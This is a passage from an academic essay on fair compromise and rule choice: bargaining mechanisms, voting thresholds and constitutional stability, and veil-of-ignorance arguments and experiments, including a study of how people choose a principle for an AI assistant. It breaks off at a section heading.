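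This can happen when bargainers build up from what both proposals grant. Suppose the frontier is a straight line from (6, 0) to (0, 12).

1. Equal gains give (4, 4). Equal losses, measured from (6, 12), give (2, 8).
2. Both proposals give party 1 at least 2 and party 2 at least 4, so the parties can take (2, 4) as settled.
3. From there, party 1 could gain at most 2 more and party 2 at most 4 more. The remaining problem is a copy of the original at one-third the size.
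4. Each later stage adds a third of what the previous one added. The total approaches (3, 6), which is the Nash rule's choice.

Equal gains and equal losses both depend on the parties' units, but here the dependence cancels out. If we halve party 2's utilities, both criteria give (3, 3), which is the same outcome in the new units. This seems a better argument for the Nash rule as a fair compromise than van Damme's result, because the parties can name the standards they believe in without having to work out which rule would serve them best. But it applies only to people who hold these two views. A utilitarian and a supporter of maximin would reach a different outcome.

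### Compromises that use only rankings

Two parties who distrust utilities altogether could compromise using only their rankings. If the menu is finite, an option's score for each party is the number of options the party likes no better, including the option itself. A compromise is an option for which the lower of the two scores is as high as possible. Echenique and Núñez (2026) note in *Compromise by "Multimatum"* that there are always one or two such options.

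Suppose only A and C have a say over the grid. A ranks the specifications Fast, Middle, Even, Local, and C ranks them in the reverse order. Fast and Local each score 4 for one party and 1 for the other, while Middle and Even each score 3 and 2. Middle and Even are both compromises, so the parties still have to choose between them.

According to Echenique and Núñez, the economists Salvador Barberà and Danilo Coelho proposed three games in 2022 that use shortlists to reach a compromise of this kind in at most four stages. A simple shortlist game shows why this works. Suppose A has to list two specifications and C then chooses one of them. A will list Fast and Middle, because any other list would let C pick Even or Local, and C will pick Middle. If C draws up the list instead, it will list Local and Even, and A will pick Even. Both games avoid the extremes, but the compromise they reach depends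 on who draws up the list.

Echenique and Núñez designed a game, the multimatum, for cases with a continuous range of options. For example, two Roman consuls, Caesar and Bibulus, might have to choose a policy between 0 and 1. Caesar wants 0 and Bibulus wants 1.

1. Caesar offers a set of policies.
2. Bibulus either picks a policy from the set, which ends the game, or rejects it and offers a set of his own. His set must be at least as large as Caesar's.
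3. If Bibulus has made a counteroffer, Caesar must pick a policy from it.

If Caesar offers only the policies from 0 to 0.2, Bibulus can reply with those from 0.8 to 1, and Caesar will have to take 0.8. Caesar does best to offer everything from 0 to 0.5. Bibulus could get no more than 0.5 by rejecting this offer, so he picks 0.5. The rule about size discourages small offers, and the person who enforces it does not need to know what either consul wants.

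However, someone must decide how to measure the size of a set. Echenique and Núñez say that the measure should be an accepted way of making the parties' utilities comparable, but they leave open how to derive one. On a finite menu, the same difficulty arises in deciding which options to list. Suppose that an engineer adds a specification worth 5 to A and 2 to C. Both parties like it less than Middle, and A prefers it to Even but C does not. Middle's lower score rises to 3 and Even's stays at 2, so Middle becomes the only compromise. Whoever writes the menu can therefore break the tie by adding an option that neither party would propose.

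Counting ranks also ignores how strong preferences are, so the 12 units C gets from Local count no more than the 10 A gets from Fast. The multimatum works only for two parties, and Echenique and Núñez think extending it to more would be difficult.

### What agreement on a mechanism presupposes

It is easy to design a game that leads to a given rule, so the existence of one says little in the rule's favor. Serrano describes a trivial example. If everyone names the same outcome and the rule selects it, they get that outcome, and otherwise they all get something bad. This works for every rule. A mechanism can support a rule only if its steps are ones that the parties would find reasonable for some other reason. Van Damme's cuts and the guarantees in the Minimal Agreement Procedure have some claim to this, but they lead to different results, and Serrano himself thinks that a rule's axioms make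 a better foundation than a game does. (The economists Kim Border and Uzi Segal apply axioms to preferences between the rules themselves.)

The parties must also agree on which outcomes are feasible, on what happens if the talks fail, and on someone to enforce the result. Nash wrote that his own game needed "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". In van Damme's mechanism, the umpire must also know the parties' utilities to apply the rules and make the cuts, which gives the parties a reason to lie about them.

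Kıbrıs illustrates this with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, which have agreed to use the Nash rule to choose a tariff t between 0 and 1. The candidate is cautious about risk and has a utility of √t, while the EU's utility is 1 − t. If both report truthfully, the tariff is 1/3. If the candidate pretends to be indifferent to risk and reports a utility of t, the tariff rises to 1/2. Whatever the EU reports, the candidate does better by hiding its caution, and a cautious EU would have the same incentive. Two parties who have agreed on the Nash rule may therefore still compete through the preferences they report.

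Van Damme's result also describes what well-informed parties would do if they cared only about their own payoffs. Someone might name the egalitarian rule because they think equal gains are fair, and would keep naming it even if another rule gave them more. Such a person can learn from the mechanism that the Nash rule would serve their interests better, but this gives them no reason to think it is fairer.

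## Agreement on rules under uncertainty about future decisions

Parties who bargain over a rule usually disagree because they can work out which rule would give them more. They have less reason to disagree if the rule will govern hundreds of decisions that nobody can predict. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They ask which voting rule self-interested people would choose before knowing what their group will vote on.

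In this theory, people choose a rule knowing their own identity and interests, so they don't have to imagine being someone else. A farmer choosing a rule for the village council knows what she owns and what she wants. But she does not know whether the proposals of the next twenty years will concern drainage, schools or bus fares, so she cannot tell how often she will be in the minority. The book's main chapter on the subject, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, compares someone in her position to a player discussing the rules of a game before it starts. To want a rule slanted in her favor, she would have to foresee some of the issues and how a generally good rule would decide them. She would also have to find another rule that would help her more on those issues than it would hurt her on all the others. Everyone else would then have to accept that rule, because Buchanan and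 Tullock assume that the constitution needs unanimous consent.

Suppose that the three grid parties will face a long series of decisions with the payoffs of the grid example, and that positions A, B and C are assigned at random each time. Each party's expected utility per decision is then the average that Harsanyi's observer calculated, so all three would agree on the utilitarian rule. Unlike the observer, though, each party compares only its own utility in different positions. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, makes the same point about voting. Voters weigh their own gains when they win against their own losses when they lose, so a selfish person and an altruistic one may choose the same rule. Repetition also makes the choice less risky than one behind the veil, because a party that does badly in one decision will probably do better in later ones, whereas people behind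 the veil get one position for life.

### The cost of losing votes and the cost of reaching agreement

Buchanan and Tullock compare rules by how many members must agree before the group can act. If any one resident could order street repairs at public expense, residents would order too many, because each would pay only a small part of the bill. The cost other people's decisions impose on a member falls as more members have to agree, and disappears under unanimity because everyone has a veto.

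The cost of reaching agreement rises at the same time. On this count alone, as *The Costs of Decision-Making* grants, dictatorship is the most efficient rule. When six members out of ten must agree, they can replace anyone who asks for too much. When all ten must agree, each can hold out for most of the gain, and many worthwhile bargains will fail. A member of a ten-person irrigation district might expect costs like these:

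| Members who must agree | Cost of losing votes | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if losing costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 401 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 155 |
| 8 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 70 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On these invented figures, the member would choose a threshold of six for ordinary business and eight for decisions that could take away someone's land. Buchanan and Tullock likewise conclude that a group should have more than one rule, with something close to unanimity for decisions about basic rights and property. The same trade-off appears in European politics. According to a textbook quoted in Gafni's *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025), British Conservatives were willing to give up a national veto because the unanimity requirement was holding back the market liberalization they wanted.

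This argument gives no reason to prefer simple majority rule. Buchanan and Tullock write that 51% of the voters "would not seem to be much preferable to 49 per cent."

### Rae's case for simple majority

In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1969) leaves bargaining costs aside and asks how often a rule will go against a typical voter, either by blocking a proposal the voter wants or by passing one the voter opposes. He assumes that voters are equally likely to favor or oppose each proposal, independently of one another, and that every issue matters equally to them. Under these assumptions, simple majority rule goes against the voter least often. Taylor (1969) proved this mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

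With three voters under simple majority, a voter who favors a proposal succeeds unless both of the others oppose it, which has a probability of 1/4. A voter who opposes it succeeds unless both of the others favor it, so either way the chance of success is 3/4. Under unanimity, a voter who opposes the proposal always succeeds, but one who favors it succeeds only 1/4 of the time, for an average of 5/8.

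| Yes votes needed | Chance of getting one's way, three voters | Five voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/8 | 17/32 |
| 2 | 6/8 | 20/32 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 22/32 |
| 4 | – | 20/32 |
| 5 | – | 17/32 |

The result holds because simple majority always satisfies the larger side. No other rule can satisfy more voters on average, and if the voters are in identical positions, each is equally likely to be among those satisfied. Simple majority therefore matches the utilitarian rule when there are two options and everyone has the same amount at stake.

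*The Calculus of Consent* reaches different conclusions about majorities than Rae does, partly because it counts losses differently. For Buchanan and Tullock, other people's decisions cannot harm a voter under unanimity, since nothing can happen without the voter's consent. Rae also counts a blocked proposal as a loss, and unanimity blocks many proposals.

He also notes that conservatives may mind an unwanted change more than an unwanted delay. With five voters and simple majority, a voter has a 5/32 chance of each. If four votes are needed, the chance of an unwanted change falls to 1/32 and that of an unwanted delay rises to 11/32. The four-vote rule is better than simple majority for anyone who thinks an unwanted change is more than one and a half times as bad as an unwanted delay, and unanimity is best for anyone who thinks it is more than four times as bad. People usually know how much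 they fear change even when they have no idea what the group will vote on, so they can still disagree about the rule. Buchanan and Tullock concede in a footnote that sharp differences between people's utility functions could prevent unanimous agreement on a constitution.

### Rules that would not vote themselves out

Buchanan and Tullock avoid the regress of rules for choosing rules by assuming unanimity at the constitutional stage. Barberà and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, instead look for a rule that voters would not replace when voting under that same rule.

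In their model, a proposal for change passes if at least s of the n voters support it. Voter i does not yet know what the proposal will be, but has a probability pᵢ of favoring it. These probabilities can differ, so some voters are more inclined to reform than others. A voter gets a utility of 1 from the preferred result and 0 otherwise, and the voters' eventual preferences are independent. Voter i's expected utility from the rule s is therefore

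Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × P(at least s − 1 of the others favor change) + (1 − pᵢ) × P(at most s − 1 of the others favor change).

The rule s is self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than s voters prefer the alternative. If an odd number of voters all have the same probability of favoring change, simple majority is everyone's first choice and the only self-stable rule.

When the probabilities differ, there may be no self-stable rule. Suppose a group of five has three reformers, who each favor change with probability 2/3, a moderate with probability 1/2, and a conservative with probability 1/3. The table gives each voter's chance of getting their way.

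| Yes votes needed | Each reformer | Moderate | Conservative | Rule that would replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 51.2% | 34.6% | 2, with five votes |
| 2 | 72.2% | 58.0% | 42.6% | 3, with two votes |
| 3 | 71.6% | 68.5% | 60.5% | 2, with three votes |
| 4 | 55.6% | 67.3% | 74.1% | 3, with four votes |
| 5 | 38.3% | 54.9% | 71.6% | 4, with five votes |

The reformers are slightly better off when two votes are enough, so they would use simple majority to lower the threshold to two. The moderate and the conservative would then have enough votes to raise it again. If the group ruled out thresholds below a majority, simple majority would remain in place, because only the conservative wants a higher threshold.

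A separate rule for constitutional change also solves the problem. If ordinary proposals need three votes but changing that threshold needs four, the three reformers cannot change it. Barberà and Jackson prove that every group has at least one self-stable constitution of this two-part kind. One such constitution uses any one voter's favorite rule for ordinary business and requires unanimity to change it, since that voter will always refuse. Stability is therefore little evidence of fairness, because the favorite rule could be very one-sided.

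Even the familiar two-part constitution, which requires a simple majority for ordinary business and two-thirds for amendments, can fail if two-thirds of the voters want a different threshold for ordinary business. Barberà and Jackson describe a weaker arrangement in California, where school bonds needed a two-thirds vote but voters could change that requirement by simple majority. In 2000, 53.4% voted to lower it to 55%.

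Barberà and Jackson consider only rules that count everyone's vote equally. Later economists have extended their model to weighted votes and to voters who already know their own preferences, among other cases. Gafni's extension allows voters to take away one another's votes, and its results are much less encouraging.

In Rae's example of five voters, each gets their way 11/16 of the time under simple majority. But three of them could vote to become a committee that decides everything by its own majority. They would then get their way 12/16 of the time, and the two outsiders only 8/16. Three votes are enough to adopt this plan, so simple majority rule would lead to its own replacement.

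Gafni considers voting rules under which extra support never hurts a proposal and unanimous votes are decisive, and proves that dictatorship is the only one certain to survive when voters are equally likely to favor or oppose each proposal. The result holds only if voters who are indifferent between two rules sometimes vote for the new one. If they always vote to keep the existing rule, a committee of three can survive too.

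Once again, a separate amendment rule helps. Gafni shows that if indifferent voters vote to keep the existing rule and only a unanimous vote can replace it, simple majority among an odd number of voters is safe from replacement by any other system of weighted votes, whatever beliefs the voters share. The same safeguard also protects a dictator. Gafni doubts that such safeguards hold in practice, because whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers through ordinary votes may be able to make the amendment rule ineffective.

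### When the uncertainty runs out

The constitutional argument is weakest when the same people keep losing. On the grid, A and B rank the four specifications in the same order and C ranks them in reverse, so C would lose a majority vote between any two of them. If later decisions follow the same pattern, C will lose every time, not the one time in four that Rae's assumptions imply. C can see this in advance, so has no reason to accept simple majority rule. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has "little relevance" for a society with sharp and lasting divisions in which one group already has the advantage. They think it can still apply to a diverse society if people move between groups often enough to keep coalitions from becoming permanent.

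Unequal stakes cause a different problem. If every decision matters ten times as much to C as to A or B, all of C's expected utilities are ten times larger, so C's ranking of the simple thresholds does not change. But C now has a case for extra votes. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) generalize Rae's result to cover this case. They show that a rule maximizes a weighted sum of the voters' chances of getting their way exactly when it is a majority rule with those weights. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the parties would have to compare what is at stake for different people to choose them.

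Stakes can matter even when everyone faces the same prospects. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, show that when preferences are correlated, another rule is sometimes better than simple majority for every voter. Suppose that whenever five voters split three to two, each voter in the minority cares three times as much as each voter in the majority. Satisfying the majority is then worth 3 in total, and satisfying the minority is worth 6. Simple majority always satisfies the majority, for a total of 3. A four-vote threshold blocks the proposal, which satisfies the majority half of the time and the minority the other half, for an average of 4.5. If each voter is equally likely to be on either side, all five should prefer the higher threshold.

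Short horizons remove the uncertainty most directly. Under Rae's assumptions, a member of a five-person group that makes 100 decisions by simple majority will very probably get their way between 60 and 78 times. A single decision allows no such averaging, and the voters may already know the proposal. Long-lived institutions face a milder form of this problem when the effects of a new rule are easy to predict. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, mention the 1993 referendum in which 53.6% of New Zealand's voters replaced first-past-the-post elections with a mixed proportional system. Even without knowing anything about future legislation, supporters of small parties could see that their parties would probably win more seats. A specification meant to govern an AI system for decades could leave its stakeholders more uncertain than one meant for a single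 season, but only if they cannot foresee whom it will favor.

People can also agree on a rule because some of them are wrong about the future. In an example from Nakada and colleagues, one group wants an amendment to pass and another wants it to fail, and each believes that more than two-thirds of the voters share its view. Both therefore support a two-thirds rule. Their unanimous agreement rests on beliefs that cannot both be true, so it is poor evidence that the rule is fair. Mongin found the same difficulty in Harsanyi's aggregation theorem when people have different beliefs.

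### Natural uncertainty and an imposed veil

People can actually make an agreement under natural uncertainty, which gives it a clear advantage over an agreement behind a veil. Someone who loses a vote under a rule they accepted took a real risk and had a real chance of winning, unlike the slaves in Rawls's example.

But under natural uncertainty, people still know whether they own land, which language they speak and whether their neighbors despise them. Buchanan and Tullock say that members of a dominant group would never choose, on economic grounds alone, rules that gave other people an equal part in government. Slaveholders who expect to remain slaveholders therefore have no reason to accept equal votes. They would have one behind Rawls's veil, because they would not know that they were slaveholders.

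Requiring unanimous consent also protects the advantages people already have. According to *Constitutional Uncertainties*, the contract in *The Calculus of Consent* starts from a laissez-faire economy. A rich landowner can refuse any constitution under which a majority might tax land heavily, much as C could demand more in the grid negotiations because C owned generators. Rawls's veil rules out this kind of bargaining.

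The two kinds of uncertainty therefore suit different questions. Natural uncertainty works best for choosing a threshold among people who already have equal votes and secure rights, and who expect to be on different sides at different times. It gives a permanent majority no reason to grant those rights, so an argument for them has to rely on something else, such as a veil that hides who is in the majority.

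## Probability and risk behind the veil: arguments and experiments

People behind a veil that hides who is in the majority still need a rule for choosing. Harsanyi's observer assumes an equal chance of being each person and maximizes expected utility, while Rawls's parties do without probabilities and protect the worst-off. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about what to believe in complete ignorance and about how much risk to accept. These two disagreements have quite different effects in the grid example.

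### Whether ignorance means equal chances

Equal chances follow from the principle of insufficient reason, usually credited to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this principle, we give possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. An observer who knows only that they will be A, B or C has no evidence that favors C, so a probability of one half for C would be arbitrary.

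The usual objection is that the probabilities depend on how we list the possibilities. Suppose that A and B live in a town and C lives in the country. An observer who counts people gives each person a probability of 1/3. An observer who counts places gives the town and the country 1/2 each, so C gets 1/2 and A and B get 1/4 each. Fast's expected utility then falls from 6.33 to 5 and Local's rises from 4.67 to 6.5, so the observer chooses Local instead of Fast. Someone who knows nothing has no more reason to count people than places.

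The reason for assigning equal probabilities to people rather than places may be ethical. Harsanyi defended equal probabilities as a way to give "the same a priori weight" to everyone's interests, and places have no interests. This seems a good answer, but it bases equal chances on a view about fairness rather than on ignorance. Mongin separates two steps in Harsanyi's argument, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal chances. He thinks that neither is logically compelling and that the second is especially easy to attack.

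Rawls's parties would find the principle even harder to apply, because they have no idea whether there are two people like C or two thousand. They could assign equal probability to every society they might belong to, but there are endless ways to list those societies.

Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one that may be bent in an unknown direction, although the principle of insufficient reason gives heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases. Economists call this preference for known over unknown chances ambiguity aversion. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* lists it, along with pessimism and risk aversion, among the cognitive biases that lead to Rawls's principles. A Rawlsian would reject the word "bias", because refusing to invent odds seems sensible when there is no evidence.

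In Mongin's own version of the argument, the observers use probabilities but need not make them equal. One attraction is that the weights on people's utilities then have a definite source, whereas in Harsanyi's version they depend on the units we choose for each person's utility.

In the grid example, suppose an observer has probability q of being C and is otherwise equally likely to be A or B. Fast has an expected utility of 9 − 8q and Local has 1 + 11q, so the observer chooses Fast if q is below 8/19, or about 42%, and Local if it is above. An observer who puts q at a third will therefore disagree with one who puts it at a half, and neither can offer evidence for their value, because the veil has removed it all. Mongin's version may describe how one person could judge impartially, but it gives a group little reason to agree.

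An expected-utility maximizer would not choose Middle or Even at any value of q, or under any other set of probabilities, because every party prefers some lottery between Fast and Local to each of them. Doubts about equal chances can therefore move the maximizer from one extreme option to another, but never to Rawls's cautious choice, which requires a different attitude to risk.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

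Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts Harsanyi's equal chances and his comparisons between people, but rejects the requirement to maximize expected utility. She starts by calculating expected utility in an unusual way, from the bottom up. Under Fast, an observer is sure of at least 1, has a two-thirds chance of getting 7 more, and has a one-third chance of getting another 2 on top of that:

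1 + 7 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 6.33.

Buchak then replaces each probability p with r(p), where the risk function r describes how much a person cares about benefits they would get only in the best p of cases. A benefit that is certain gets a weight of 1, an impossible one gets 0, and a higher probability never gets a lower weight. She calls the result risk-weighted expected utility.

If r(p) = p², a two-thirds chance counts as 4/9 and a one-third chance as 1/9, so Fast is worth 1 + 28/9 + 2/9 = 4.33. Someone with this risk function judges the odds correctly and may value each result exactly as Harsanyi's observer does, but cares more about how things go in the worse cases. Buchak argues that this is just as rational as treating all cases alike.

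With the more general function r(p) = pᵏ, a higher k means more caution, and the four specifications are worth:

- Fast: 1 + 7(2/3)ᵏ + 2(1/3)ᵏ
- Middle: 3 + 3(2/3)ᵏ
- Even: 4
- Local: 1 + 11(1/3)ᵏ

| k | Fast | Middle | Even | Local | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.84 | 5.71 | 4 | 9.36 | Local |
| 1 | 6.33 | 5.00 | 4 | 4.67 | Fast |
| 2 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4 | 2.22 | Fast or Middle |
| 2.5 | 3.67 | 4.09 | 4 | 1.71 | Middle |
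| 3 | 3.15 | 3.89 | 4 | 1.41 | Even |

Fast is the best choice when k is between about 0.36 and 2, Middle between 2 and about 2.7, and Even above that. Only someone who strongly prefers risk would choose Local. Changing the attitude to risk, while keeping the probabilities and utilities fixed, is therefore enough to reproduce the choices of the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules. Moving from Middle to Even loses 2 in each of the two better positions and gains 1 in the worst, so it is worthwhile only for someone who gives the worst position more than two-thirds of the total weight.

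Under expected utility theory, the figures in the table described which gambles each party would accept. In Buchak's theory, the risk function accounts for part of a person's attitude to gambles, so the figures must now measure how much each result is worth to that person.

This also weakens the earlier case against Middle, which relied on all three parties preferring a lottery with a 75% chance of Fast and a 25% chance of Local. If B's risk function is p², the lottery is worth 1 + 7 × 0.75², or about 4.9, to B. Middle is worth 6 to B, so B prefers Middle and the parties are no longer unanimous.

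### How cautious a group should be

Reasonable people differ about risk, so Buchak needs a way to choose one risk function for everyone behind the veil. She considers how we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt their shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might risk the heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should use ice on theirs unless you know they would take the risk.

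Buchak's Risk Principle generalizes from this case. When we do not know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If everyone behind the veil follows this principle, they will all rank the options the same way. They will give some weight to everyone, and extra weight to people who are worse off than others. Buchak calls this view relative prioritarianism.

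Buchak supports it by considering what people could complain about. Under Fast, C could complain about getting 1 instead of 4, and under Even, A could complain about getting 4 instead of 10. She thinks both complaints need an answer, but C's needs a stronger one because C is worse off. She rejects maximin because it gives the better-off no answer. They might accept losing 20 units so that the worse-off can gain 10, but they could hardly be expected to accept losing 2,000.

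This position is attractive and avoids Harsanyi's most extreme counterexamples to the difference principle. Its main weakness is that Buchak does not say how cautious a reasonable person can be. She says that a person who never drives because of the risk of an accident is clearly too cautious, but admits there may be no precise line. The location of that line matters on the grid, where the group should choose Fast if reasonable caution ends at k = 1.5 and Even if it ends at 3.

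The same is true of the four economies used earlier to illustrate Rawls's view. The better-off and worse-off halves get 30 and 11 under Growth, and 16 and 13 under Incentives. Growth is better for any k below 3, so relative prioritarians could easily disagree with Rawls even after ruling out Bonded to protect basic liberties.

Buchak also mentions a different risk function, based on the median or typical risk attitude in the actual population. She says that this would give extra weight to the very worst-off, but also to the very best-off, presumably because many people like long shots. Few supporters of the veil would welcome that result, which shows how much her conclusion depends on the Risk Principle.

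I may choose ice for a stranger because the same person will bear the pain or enjoy the relief. Under Fast, however, one person (C) loses and another (A) gains. Buchak answers that individuals may take whatever risks they like with their own lives, but nobody may shift benefits from one person to another because of their own taste for risk, so society needs a single fixed attitude to risk. This reply is reasonable, but it seems to depend mostly on the argument from complaints. If we already accept that worse-off people are owed a stronger justification, we can give them priority without imagining any gamble.

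Rawls would instead object that Buchak's observers know what share of the population is in each position. He hides this information from his parties because he thinks a fair agreement on basic institutions should not depend on how many people would be on the losing side.

### Whether decision theory can settle the dispute

That objection suggests that Harsanyi and Rawls were using the veil for different purposes. Harsanyi wanted to describe a sympathetic and impartial observer, while Rawls wanted to describe an agreement that free and equal people could make and keep. Mongin places Harsanyi in the tradition that bases ethics on impartiality, and notes that Rawls also belongs to the social contract tradition. Some philosophers conclude that showing which rule for risky choices is correct cannot settle the dispute, because the two veils represent different moral ideals and each supports its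 author's principle.

This seems right about probabilities. Equal chances are a natural way to represent equal concern, and withholding the odds is a natural way to stop people from bargaining over the terms of an agreement. However, Harsanyi also thought that maximin was irrational, and if he was right, no moral ideal could justify using it for uncertain choices. As Rawls later relied less on maximin, the difference in ideals came to matter more.

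Utilitarians can also argue for their principle without relying on any view about risk. They can model the economy each principle would produce, including how people would respond to its taxes and rewards, and try to show that everyone would do better under the utilitarian one. If they succeeded, the parties could choose the utilitarian principle whatever they thought about probability, since it would be better for them whoever they turned out to be. This result would also answer the complaint that utilitarians sacrifice some people for others.

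On a fixed menu, though, the utilitarian choice can never give its worst-off party more than maximin would, because maximin picks the option whose worst-off party does best. On the grid, Fast gives C 1 and Even gives everyone 4. The strategy can succeed only if the two principles lead to different menus, for example because people work harder under one of them, or because Rawls's basic liberties exclude some very productive arrangement. The strategy therefore depends on economic assumptions that a Rawlsian could reasonably dispute.

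### Groups that choose a principle together

Philosophers disagree about what people would choose behind a veil, so some researchers have tried to find out by experiment. The best-known studies began in the 1980s, when the political scientists Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey had groups of five students choose a principle for dividing real money. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) collects 98 of these experiments from the United States, Canada and Poland.

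The basic experiment had these steps:

1. Students read about four principles: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average with a guaranteed floor, or maximize the average with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. They had to pass a test on them.
2. Each student practiced by choosing a principle for four income tables, then drew an income class at random and earned $1 for every $10,000 of income.
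3. The group discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average, and had to agree unanimously by secret ballot. The students had not seen the tables for this stage, but they knew that the stakes were higher.
4. The experimenters picked a table that fitted the group's principle and assigned the students to income classes at random. If the group had failed to agree, they picked any table at random.

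Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten chose to maximize average income without a floor, and only one chose to maximize the lowest income. These totals include versions of the experiment that had larger differences in pay, put part of a $40 credit at risk, or left out the word "justice". Only seven groups failed to reach a required unanimous decision, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters ended the session at the first deadlock instead of letting discussion continue.

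This result counts against both Harsanyi and Rawls. The group stage was fairly close to Rawls's original position, since the students didn't know their own position or the range of possible incomes. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had expected a compromise, partly because the economists Roger Howe and John Roemer had shown in 1981 that moderately cautious people would tend to settle on a guaranteed floor.

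But a floor can lead to either Middle or Even on the grid, depending on its level, so the amounts that groups chose are as important as the principle. In North America, the average floor at each site was between about $10,300 and $11,300, just above the $10,000 that the authors used as the poverty level. In Poland, it was $19,733. The North American groups seem to have wanted to prevent poverty more than to raise the lowest income as far as possible. The transcripts fit this reading, since many students worried about hunger and homelessness but also wanted to reward hard work and keep a chance of getting rich.

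### When a bad position costs more

Later experiments found little more support for the difference principle. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, report that 13.7% of participants followed it in one veil experiment and 9% in another. They thought support was low because nobody in a laboratory risks losing anything essential, whereas Rawls was concerned with primary goods.

They therefore designed an experiment in which a low payment also damaged a person's later prospects. Each participant chose how to divide money between two positions, without knowing which would be theirs. The options ran from (240, 0) to (80, 80), and each 20 units the richer player gave up brought the poorer player only 10. Afterwards, both players earned more money by moving sliders on a screen to exactly 50. In the main version, only players who had received at least 75 could see a number showing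 the slider's position, which made the task much easier. Only the equal division gave both players this advantage.

Most participants now chose the equal division. This supports Rawls's view that people become cautious when a bad position would harm their future, but it does not show that they use maximin. The average payment is 120 under (240, 0) and 80 under the equal division. But each correct slider earns 30 units, so a participant who expected the numbers to help them get at least three more sliders right would expect to earn more by choosing the equal division. Someone who only wanted to maximize expected earnings could therefore make the same choice as Rawls's parties.

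Teng and colleagues also describe a 2004 experiment by Kaisa Herne and Maria Suojanen. In it, 60% of participants followed the difference principle when there was no veil and failing to agree was very costly, but few did so behind a veil. If this result is reliable, the need to reach an agreement may help the worst-off more than ignorance does.

### When the veil favors the greater good

A different group of studies seems to support Harsanyi. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) had people think through a moral dilemma from behind a veil and then judge the ordinary version. In the footbridge case, pushing one person into the path of a trolley would save five others. People who had first imagined an equal chance of being any of the six were more likely to approve of pushing. The veil also led to more utilitarian answers about a medical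 dilemma, self-driving cars and a real donation to charity. The researchers ruled out three other explanations: anchoring, reasoning about probabilities, and a general habit of taking other people's perspective.

These results are less of a problem for Rawls than they seem. In the footbridge case, an observer has a five-in-six chance of surviving if someone pushes and a one-in-six chance if nobody does. The worst result is death either way, so any observer who cares only about surviving should prefer the better odds, however cautious they are. Even maximin, with its usual tie-break, recommends saving the five. The study shows that the veil makes people more impartial, but this dilemma can't distinguish Harsanyi's view from Buchak's or Rawls's.

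Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, give clearer evidence of impartiality. They asked 414 people, then another 1,276, whether a younger or an older patient should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants normally opposed favoring the young, but reasoning behind the veil reversed this and removed the self-serving difference between age groups. Here too, a utilitarian and a supporter of maximin could agree on saving the younger patient, if dying young is the worst thing that can happen to either patient.

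### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the veil on a choice on which the two sides do differ. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, each person played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were actually bots. Each player was randomly assigned one of four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or work in the densest fields to collect as many trees as possible. Some participants chose before they knew their own field, and others chose afterwards.

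In the larger of the two studies that used the basic version (890 participants), the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. The effect was similar in three of the other studies, including one in which participants knew they were playing with bots. In the fifth study, the researchers showed charts of the results but replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The description of a rule may therefore matter as much as whether people know their position.

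The researchers also examined why people chose as they did. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. This is evidence against treating the veil purely as a problem about risk, but the comparison is uneven. Participants explained themselves after choosing, and someone who has just picked the option that helps the disadvantaged will naturally mention fairness. A general questionnaire about risk is much less closely tied to the choice.

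Better evidence comes from an experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues describe. People behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off position when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. They faced personal risk in both cases, so something besides that risk must have influenced their decisions.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave each participant a new field and asked what they would choose for another round. In the study of 890 people, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now gain by switching. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen without it. The veil did not make people who had chosen the largest harvest more likely to keep that choice. These results give some support to Rawls's claim that people will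 go on accepting principles that protect the worst-off. But the extra round was hypothetical, so nobody gave up money by keeping their choice.

### From a laboratory veil to a hypothetical one

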